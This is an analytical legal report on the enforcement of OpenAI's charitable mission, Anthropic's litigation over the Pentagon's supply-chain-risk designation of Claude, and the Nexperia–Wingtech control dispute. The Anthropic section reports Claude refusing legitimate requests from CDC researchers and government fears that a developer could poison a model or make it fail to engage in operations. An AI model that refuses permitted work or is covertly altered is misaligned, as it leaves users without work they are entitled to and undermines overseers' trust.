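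The first argument for letting private parties enforce a charity's mission is that public enforcement is weak. An attorney general has thousands of charities to watch and may not want a long fight with one of the state's most valuable companies. One of the promises Bonta obtained, that OpenAI would stay in California, is good for the state but has little to do with OpenAI's mission. Musk's lawsuit also revealed Brockman's notes and Microsoft's early doubts, which the negotiations with the attorneys general had not made public. Philanthropy Roundtable, which defends donors' control over how charities use their gifts, has proposed a model law that would give more donors the right to sue.

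But Musk was a poor example of such a guardian. He ran a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost its leaders or its investors, and he had once proposed attaching OpenAI to his own car company. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because xAI was itself a for-profit company in the same business. A private litigant can also drop a good claim in return for something that helps only him. Musk could still have been right that OpenAI broke a promise, but these are reasons not to rely on him to protect a public mission.

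The time limit also works poorly when a private person sues to protect a charity. The people the charity was supposed to benefit had no say in when Musk sued, even if it makes sense to protect defendants from old accusations and to hold Musk to what he knew. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so Bonta or his successor could in principle challenge the 2019 transfer until 2029, though the office has little reason to do so after accepting the restructuring.

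## Anthropic v. US Department of War: who sets the terms of a model's use

In February and March 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from defence work after the company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California struck down most of the government's measures, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order that keeps Claude out of defence contracts. Neither court decided what the military may use Claude for.

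### From a contract dispute to a ban

The US military started using Claude in 2024, when the Department of War was still called the Department of Defense. Judge Rita Lin recounted what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without a human decision. While those limits were in force, the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

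That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to grant an exception.

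The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions could fit the same offer, because allowing exceptions by telephone is less restrictive than a flat ban but still requires an officer to call a supplier during an operation.

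| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he will designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
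| About an hour later | Hegseth orders the designation and forbids all the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic |
| 2 March | Michael writes a four-page memo on the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs designations under two laws |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notices, and Michael emails Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here" |
| 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
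| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts |

The orders of 27 February did much more than end a contract. Read literally, Hegseth's order covered Google and Amazon, which both sell to the military. Each also owns at least 10 per cent of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

### Two laws, two definitions

Hegseth relied on two laws about supply-chain risk, and challenges under them go to different courts. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that foreign-made components would leave military systems open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of the risk, quoted in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, is broader than the older law's.

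| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Reach | The department's national security systems | The department's information technology, with a possible extension to civilian agencies after a review |
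| Where a company sues | A federal district court | The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, the secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic was the first US company to publicly receive such a designation, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

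### The ruling in California

On 26 March Lin issued an interim order that barred the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation, which restored the position before the posts of 27 February. Her order didn't require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to another provider. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

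Lin gave final judgment on 27 August without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway.

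The government argued that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had not spoken publicly. Lin rejected this partly because the limits had been in force for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures by accepting the clause on 27 February, which makes it hard to argue that refusing the clause caused them.

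Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't contest, that once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't reach it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A new version has to pass tests by the department and its cloud providers before it replaces the old one. The government then pointed to the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the department itself decides when to install a new model, so it had time to hear Anthropic first.

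She ruled that the designation also violated § 3252. The law concerns covert acts such as hidden malicious code, while Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no law authorized his ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, but it never withdrew the ban.

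Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but the department may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action, or no action at all.

### The ruling in Washington

Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they acknowledged the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed this against the danger of "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI during an active conflict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's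 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they called the risk to Anthropic "relatively contained". Anthropic had estimated its possible losses at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. On 25 September they upheld the designation, with Henderson dissenting.

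Katsas's opinion depends on his reading of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implies a bad motive, since it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition. Katsas read it more neutrally, to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it, whatever the reason. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

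The majority cited two incidents. In the first, Claude refused requests from researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin noted that the CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident shows that Anthropic can train a model to refuse requests, but it is weak evidence that a version built and tested for the military would refuse them in battle.

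The other incident concerned an overseas military operation. The majority said Anthropic had claimed the operation would break its terms of use, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. Lin described a single remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

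Even if both incidents were minor, Lin's findings don't resolve all of the majority's concern. She found that Anthropic can't interfere with a model once the department has installed it, but a model can also fail because of how its developer trained it. Tests can't cover every situation, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths even if the developer meant well.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on AI policy. The department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

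Henderson thought Congress wrote § 4713 to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the law required malicious intent. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her objection also applies outside AI. The majority's definition could cover a truck with a speed limiter, because the manufacturer that fits the limiter also controls how its product works. The secretary would still have to find that the limiter endangered national security and that no milder measure would work, but a court would ask only whether those findings were reasonable.

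### How both rulings can stand

Steptoe points out that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. It held only that § 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. The department can therefore lose under the narrower law and still exclude Claude under the wider one. An aircraft company has to keep Claude out of its work for the Air Force but can use Claude to design airliners. Civilian agencies can use Claude too, because Lin's injunction prevents them from carrying out Trump's order.

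The difference between the two laws doesn't explain the constitutional disagreement, because both courts had to decide why the department excluded Anthropic. Lin concluded that it was because of the company's speech, while the majority concluded that it was because the company refused to sign. Lin had more evidence, since she was also judging the two orders of 27 February, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute, so it is hard to believe that he had a different motive for each.

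The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, a company the department had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. In that case the court refused to presume that a chance to respond in advance would have made no difference. Five weeks later the majority decided that a hearing beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision on Anthropic.

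On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on notice and extends a law about hostile foreigners to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case at that point. Any appeal against Lin's final judgment would go to the appeals court for the western states, which isn't bound by the D.C. Circuit's rulings.

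### How far judges should defer in wartime

US courts usually defer to officials' predictions about national security, because judges have less information and aren't responsible for defence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to such predictions but not to the government's reading of the First Amendment. In a 2019 case about the census, the Court required agencies to give genuine reasons for their decisions and said judges don't have to accept contrived ones. Governments ask for similar deference when they invoke the World Trade Organization's security exception.

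Lin and Katsas applied deference differently. The majority asked whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour. Lin wrote that the designation would fail even with "maximum deference", because nobody had given a concrete reason to expect sabotage. She also doubted the government's sincerity. Michael prepared the factual case for the designation one business day after Hegseth had announced it, then kept negotiating with Anthropic, which he had just called hostile. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

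The threat to use the Defense Production Act is weaker evidence of bad faith than Lin suggested when she reasoned that a company can't be both essential to national security and a danger to it. A military that depends on a supplier it doesn't trust has more reason to worry about that supplier. But this doesn't explain why, a day after the designation, the department said it was close to a new contract.

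The government argues that the case is about military command. The law already limits what soldiers may do, and elected leaders answer for how they fight. An officer planning an operation has to know that a system will work, and can't wait for a company or a judge to interpret a phrase such as "mass surveillance". If a court forces the department to keep a supplier it distrusts, the judges take responsibility for a military risk they can't assess. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful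 military uses.

Anthropic answers that it never asked a court to make the department buy Claude. The department may choose its suppliers, and ordinary rules let it end contracts or exclude a contractor after notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic objects to the department using a law against saboteurs to punish a company for its public statements and negotiating position. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of their own technology. If the government can give a supplier a label meant for enemies because it refused certain terms, other suppliers will agree to terms they consider unsafe.

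Anthropic's argument is very strong against the orders of 27 February, because they included a ban on unrelated business between private companies. Such a ban goes beyond procurement, and a judge can strike it down without managing a war. The argument is weaker against the exclusion of Claude from the department's own systems, because the department could have stopped buying Claude without giving a reason.

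Subcontractors are the difficult case. The government claimed that its ordinary powers don't cover them adequately. Lin pointed to a rule that stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has barred. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, so the government's point had some merit. Michael hadn't made that point in his memo, though, and officials have a weak claim to deference on reasons they first give after being sued.

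### Why no neutral party decided

US government contracts usually contain a procedure for disputes under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. A contracting officer decides the company's claim, and the company can appeal to a specialist board or the Court of Federal Claims. This procedure could have been used to settle a dispute about existing terms, such as whether they allowed Claude's use in the overseas operation. It couldn't have been used to settle whether Anthropic had to accept a new clause, because a contract claim depends on rights the parties already have.

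Anthropic might not have been able to use the procedure anyway. It supplied Claude Gov through other companies, and normally only the company that holds the main contract can bring a claim. A would-be subcontractor also can't challenge the award of a contract at the Court of Federal Claims, which hears only actual or prospective bidders, as Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc That Only "Actual Or Prospective Bidders* explains. (Lin's order does not describe the dispute clause in Anthropic's own $200 million agreement, which may have been different.)

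The Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996 allows federal agencies to agree to binding arbitration, but the agency head must first issue guidance on its use in consultation with the attorney general, and the parties must set a maximum award. The Act also advises agencies to consider avoiding arbitration when a case involves significant questions of government policy. The limits of military AI clearly raise such questions, so arbitration over them would have been much harder to approve than arbitration over unpaid invoices.

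Expert determination would have suited the question of whether Anthropic could change a model after installation. An engineer with a security clearance could have answered it for the department, probably within days. No one contested Anthropic's evidence on this once the company had a chance to present it. But the answer might not have prevented the ban, because it would not have addressed Hegseth's motive if Lin is right that he wanted to punish criticism, or if Katsas is right that he wanted the clause.

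The parties could also have asked a neutral panel to decide whether a particular use violated either of the two limits. Suppose the department wanted Claude to search the phone records of 50,000 Americans for links to a foreign spy. Somebody would have to decide whether this was mass surveillance. If Anthropic decided, a supplier would control a government operation, but the limit would do little to restrain the department if it could decide for itself.

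A panel would avoid both problems, but each side had reasons to refuse it. The department had already objected to a telephone call, and a panel would have required it to show secret plans to outsiders and wait for their answer. Anthropic might have had to accept a ruling that allowed a use it considered wrong, and it had no way to check whether the department obeyed. Both also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and Anthropic was prepared to lose the contract. The department had even less reason to let a neutral party decide because it could threaten a sanction that would cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* criticizes the department for abandoning its published strategy on rights in AI systems in favour of threats and punishment.

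The two courts could decide only whether the government's measures were lawful. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, Hegseth can decline to buy Claude. A government win would not require Anthropic to sell it without the limits. To obtain Claude on its own terms, the department would have to persuade Anthropic or compel it under the Defense Production Act, and compelling it would probably start another lawsuit. Congress could settle the underlying question for every supplier by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, or by forbidding suppliers to impose their own.

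## Nexperia and Manus: governments that take or reverse control of a company

Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government and then an Amsterdam court removed Wingtech's control over important decisions about Nexperia. Courts in the two countries have since given the parties contradictory orders. Nexperia's chips do simple jobs in cars and household appliances, so the dispute is evidence about control of the supply of basic chips, not of AI accelerators, the powerful chips used to train and run models.

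### How Wingtech lost control

Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, estimates that Nexperia makes 110 billion chips a year and meets about 40 per cent of the European car industry's needs. Its factories in Germany and Britain make silicon discs called wafers. Its factories in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. Neither group of factories can work for long without the other unless it finds a replacement.

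On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant for wartime and similar emergencies. His order barred Nexperia for one year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, according to *Government intervention*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

Karremans gave his reasons in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament. He accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside Nexperia. Karremans also mentioned plans to close or shrink the European sites. He denied that the state had taken control, saying the order only let him block harmful decisions while normal production continued. But the order still took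 away much of the owner's control, because every major change needed the minister's permission.

The next day, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber to intervene. This division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal handles disputes about how companies are run. In October it suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under a court-appointed administrator.

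China responded on 4 October by requiring export permits for chips from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Car makers ran short of chips, and Honda had to stop producing some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The Chinese factories stopped following orders from the Dutch headquarters and complained that it had interrupted their wafer supply. On 1 November, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced that exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

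The suspension did little for Wingtech because the court's measures stayed in force. Karremans told parliament that these measures made him more confident that he could suspend the order safely. He could therefore make a concession to China without letting Zhang return. But he couldn't offer to return control to Wingtech, because only judges could do that. China's commerce ministry calls the court's "wrongful ruling" a key obstacle to a solution.

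The table shows the four main proceedings as they stood in mid-November 2026.

| Proceeding | Legal basis | Sum claimed | What it can enforce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry at the Enterprise Chamber, Amsterdam | Dutch company law | None, but penalties of up to €300 million for disobedience | Changes to the directors and voting rights of the Dutch companies | Investigation under way |
| Wingtech against the Netherlands | China–Netherlands investment treaty | More than $8 billion | Payment, from state assets that immunity doesn't protect | Notice given, no registered case reported |
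| Wingtech against Nexperia, Dongguan | China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control | Orders over assets and companies in China | Assets frozen, no trial yet |
| Nexperia against Wingtech, Amsterdam | Alleged breach of agreements within the group and harmful competition | $2 billion | Payment, from assets in the Netherlands or where courts recognize the judgment | Announced, but not served or registered by 4 November, according to Wingtech |

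### The Enterprise Chamber

Yuching Holding, Wingtech's Hong Kong subsidiary, still owns its shares in Nexperia, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. But the Enterprise Chamber has taken away Yuching's majority of the votes until the proceedings end. The chamber left Yuching control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

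Dutch company law allows these measures before anyone has proved wrongdoing. On 11 February 2026 the chamber found valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia had been managed and ordered an investigation. It found that the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy in anticipation of sanctions without consulting his colleagues, and that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry.

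Once the investigators report, a party can ask the chamber to decide whether there was mismanagement. If it finds mismanagement, the chamber can dismiss directors or annul company decisions. Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion* states as fact that Zhang misappropriated trade secrets, but the chamber hasn't yet made a final finding of mismanagement against anyone.

Wingtech doubts that the court acted independently of the government. Just Auto, a car industry news site, reports that Wingtech appealed on 26 November 2025, arguing that the first decisions, taken "in a single day", were unfair partly because of the state's role. The state had joined the case to explain the minister's order. The court says it considered only the interests of Nexperia and its business, and that the order played no role in its February ruling. I find this mostly convincing, because Nexperia's own directors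 brought the case and such courts ordinarily deal with conflicts of interest. But the directors went to court one day after the minister acted, so I can see why Wingtech regards the two interventions as one.

The temporary measures have already lasted more than a year. Another Dutch court's decision, cited in EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026), gives December 2026 as the provisional date for the investigators' report. Even if they clear Zhang, Wingtech will by then have been without control of Nexperia for about fourteen months.

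Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that fall is an accounting effect, because Wingtech can no longer include Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China in its accounts. But Wingtech's auditor also couldn't verify 57 per cent of its assets, and the Shanghai exchange has marked its shares as at risk of delisting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

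The chamber had a good reason to act early, because a judgment two years later would have come too late if Zhang was moving machines and technology abroad. The same would be true of model weights that someone can copy. But interim measures can also do lasting harm to the party that turns out to be right.

The chamber could change who controlled the Dutch companies within days, but it couldn't enforce the new management's authority over the factories in China. In its February ruling, the chamber described a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia that had opened after its October measures and badly disrupted production. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese business has since been testing Chinese wafer suppliers and making chips from larger, 12-inch wafers. As the Chinese business continues to operate separately, it depends less on wafers from Europe,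 and a court in Amsterdam can achieve less by giving anyone control of the whole company.

### The treaty claim against the Netherlands

Wingtech filed a notice of arbitration against the Dutch state in 2025, according to *A Crash Foretold*, Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. The notice started a six-month period in which the two sides were supposed to seek a settlement. According to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*, in May 2026 Wingtech put the damage to itself and its investors at more than $8 billion, which is nearly twice what it paid for Nexperia.

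The six months have passed, but press reports up to mid-November 2026 mention no registered case. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, can register claims quickly. According to its *Procedural Order No. 3*, it registered a Belgian ExxonMobil company's claim against the Netherlands three weeks after the company filed it. Wingtech could have started a confidential arbitration outside ICSID, but it seems more likely to be holding the claim back while it uses the Chinese court, which can freeze Nexperia's assets immediately.

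Wingtech's most ambitious argument would be indirect expropriation, in which a state leaves an investor with legal title but takes away most of the title's value. LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) argues that the Dutch government went beyond ordinary regulation when it removed lawfully appointed managers. But the Enterprise Chamber, not the government, suspended Zhang. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the minister's order was an expropriation, because the minister hadn't used it to block any specific decision before it was suspended.

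A claim of unfair treatment has a lower threshold. Wingtech could argue that no investor would expect a minister to use a 1952 emergency law in peacetime. The Netherlands could answer that the law was already in force when Wingtech bought Nexperia, and that governments now treat chip supplies as a security matter. Showing that the minister misapplied the law wouldn't be enough, because past tribunals have looked for something worse, such as blatant disregard of the law or bad faith.

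Wingtech could also argue that the order broke the treaty's promise that investors may move their capital out of the country. The treaty may define an investment broadly enough to cover, besides money, the machines and intellectual property that the minister wanted to keep in Europe.

The treaty has no security exception, a clause that lets a state set aside its obligations when it needs to protect its essential security. The Netherlands would have to rely on necessity, a defence under general international law. It would need to prove that a grave and imminent danger threatened an essential interest, and that it had no other way to protect that interest. China's export restrictions support the claim of danger, because they showed how quickly European factories stop without these chips. But China imposed them in response to the order, which had therefore helped cause the kind of shortage that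 the minister wanted to prevent. This makes it harder to argue that the order was the only way to protect the interest.

Proving the amount of the loss may be even harder. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted by Techzine, thinks Wingtech is unlikely to win the full sum. He points out that the Netherlands can blame much of the damage on the Enterprise Chamber, which acted almost immediately after the minister.

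Suppose Wingtech's stake fell in value from $5 billion to $2 billion, and a tribunal attributed a tenth of that loss to the minister's order, which was in force for 50 days. The tribunal would award $300 million. International law treats a country's courts as part of the state, so Wingtech could also claim for what the chamber did. But tribunals rarely hold a state liable for a court decision unless the proceedings were seriously unfair.

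Even a complete victory probably wouldn't return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, partly because other countries have to enforce only the money part of an ICSID award. A tribunal's instruction to withdraw the minister's order would change little, because the order is already suspended. Wingtech needs its voting rights back, and a Dutch minister can't tell judges to return them. The government would probably prefer to pay damages, as states usually do. Wingtech also couldn't expect to keep its shares and be paid their full value.

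Tribunals sometimes order a state to do more than pay compensation. In the ExxonMobil case, the tribunal told the Netherlands to halt litigation against the company in national courts, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Says Netherlands Should Suspend Litigation Opposing Oil Arbitration* (2025). But it refused to stop the government from imposing new levies on the company. A tribunal is more willing to protect its own proceedings than to tell a government how to regulate an industry. If Wingtech starts an arbitration, it might get an order against Dutch lawsuits that interfere with its claim, but probably not one that reinstates Zhang.

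### The lawsuit in Dongguan

On 22 May 2026, Wingtech and Yuching announced a lawsuit in Dongguan, in southern China. They want 8 billion yuan in damages and the return of control over Nexperia. They rely on China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids any person or organization from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court.

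Under this law Wingtech can sue those who obeyed the Dutch measures rather than the state that made them. Chinese courts have no jurisdiction over the Dutch government, as The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* points out. The defendants are Nexperia, its holding company, its equipment business ITEC and three senior executives, including Stefan Tilger, who became interim chief executive after the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang. Tilger may owe damages in China if he follows the Enterprise Chamber's rulings, but he breaks Dutch law if he doesn't.

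Nexperia (2026) replied that the directors had gone to the Enterprise Chamber only to stop severe mismanagement. On Nexperia's account, they were using a procedure open to any Dutch company with a similar problem, not carrying out a foreign sanction. The Dongguan court would have to decide whether a neutral law can become a "discriminatory" measure when a court applies it to a Chinese owner.

The Dongguan court has already given Wingtech useful protection. In late August it froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, including their stakes in five Chinese companies. The order took effect immediately, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The frozen assets would cover about 27 per cent of the damages Wingtech wants.

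The freeze changes little in daily operations because it covers only businesses that had already stopped following Nexperia's instructions, and Nexperia has played it down for that reason. But it lasts until August 2029, and Tom's Hardware notes that no settlement dividing the Chinese businesses can be completed before then unless the court suspends the freeze. Wingtech asked for the freeze and could probably have it lifted, so it now has close to a veto over the sale of these businesses.

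On 2 November 2026 Wingtech received a broader order from the same court. It forbids six respondents from selling, transferring or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, or disposing of certain intellectual property. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that the managers appointed by the Dutch court had proposed to leave Wingtech with the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest, selling the majority to outside investors. Wingtech rejected the plan as an expropriation.

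A Chinese court can't change a Dutch company's shareholder register, but its order may still deter buyers. A car maker or investment fund that bought Nexperia shares in defiance of the order could face lawsuits in China, so a buyer with factories or customers there might stay away even if the sale were legal in the Netherlands.

### Nexperia's claim for $2 billion

In early November 2026 Nexperia announced its own lawsuit in Amsterdam, seeking $2 billion plus interest from Wingtech, Zhang and two Nexperia companies in China. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia accuses the defendants of building a competing supply chain in China and disrupting its business. Nexperia also says that the Chinese companies broke agreements within the group. Wingtech rejects the accusations and how Nexperia calculated the damages.

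Nexperia may find it hard to collect the money because the two Chinese companies and most of Wingtech's other assets are in China, where Wingtech would certainly resist a Dutch judgment. The obvious target in the Netherlands is the block of Nexperia shares, but Yuching owns those, and it isn't among the defendants Wingtech has named. Nexperia would have to find a way to reach Yuching's property or pursue Wingtech's stake in Yuching in Hong Kong.

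Nexperia's claim could still be useful in negotiations. Wingtech is demanding about $1.2 billion from Nexperia in Dongguan, and each side could drop its claim in a settlement. But Nexperia's claim may not be only tactical, because the damage could be very large if Wingtech did set up a rival to its own subsidiary while a court was trying to hold the company together.

### Two courts with contradictory orders

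On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered further measures against Wingtech. According to a Nexperia statement reported in Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026), the chamber had found that Wingtech and Nexperia's Chinese business had undermined its earlier rulings. The chamber told Wingtech, Zhang and others not to interfere in Nexperia's normal business and to respect the powers of the officials it had appointed, who may look for a long-term solution.

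The ruling requires Wingtech to withdraw certain claims it filed in Dongguan, China, in May and bars it from enforcing the Chinese court's November order. Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026), a Dutch news report, also describes the duty to withdraw claims. 24-ore's *Wingtech do të apelojë vendimin e gjykatës holandeze për Nexperia-n*, an Albanian summary of Reuters' reporting, says there are two claims and that the order to withdraw them applies to both Wingtech and Yuching. Penalties for breaking the measures can reach €300 million in total.

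An order to stop or withdraw a case before another court is called an anti-suit order. It doesn't bind the foreign judges, so the Dongguan court can carry on if Wingtech doesn't withdraw the case. The order puts pressure on Wingtech, which would have to pay for continuing. English courts have used such orders for centuries, but courts on the European continent have traditionally been wary of them. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that courts in one EU country may not use them to stop a case in another. That ban didn't protect Wingtech's lawsuit, because China is outside the EU.

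According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech said it would appeal in the Netherlands and that the ruling couldn't be recognized or enforced in China. It argued that the Dutch court had exceeded its jurisdiction by using fines to stop lawsuits and block the enforcement of court orders inside China. It also warned that anyone who helped violate the Chinese orders could be liable under Chinese law.

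Wingtech is almost certainly right that the Dutch order has no direct force in China. A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce a foreign order to abandon a case that the Chinese court had accepted. But Wingtech can still lose money in the Netherlands. Under Dutch law, penalties of this kind go to the party that obtained the order, here Nexperia. If Yuching became liable for a penalty, Nexperia could in principle try to collect it from Yuching's Nexperia shares, which are in the Netherlands, and Wingtech could lose part of the company it is trying to recover.

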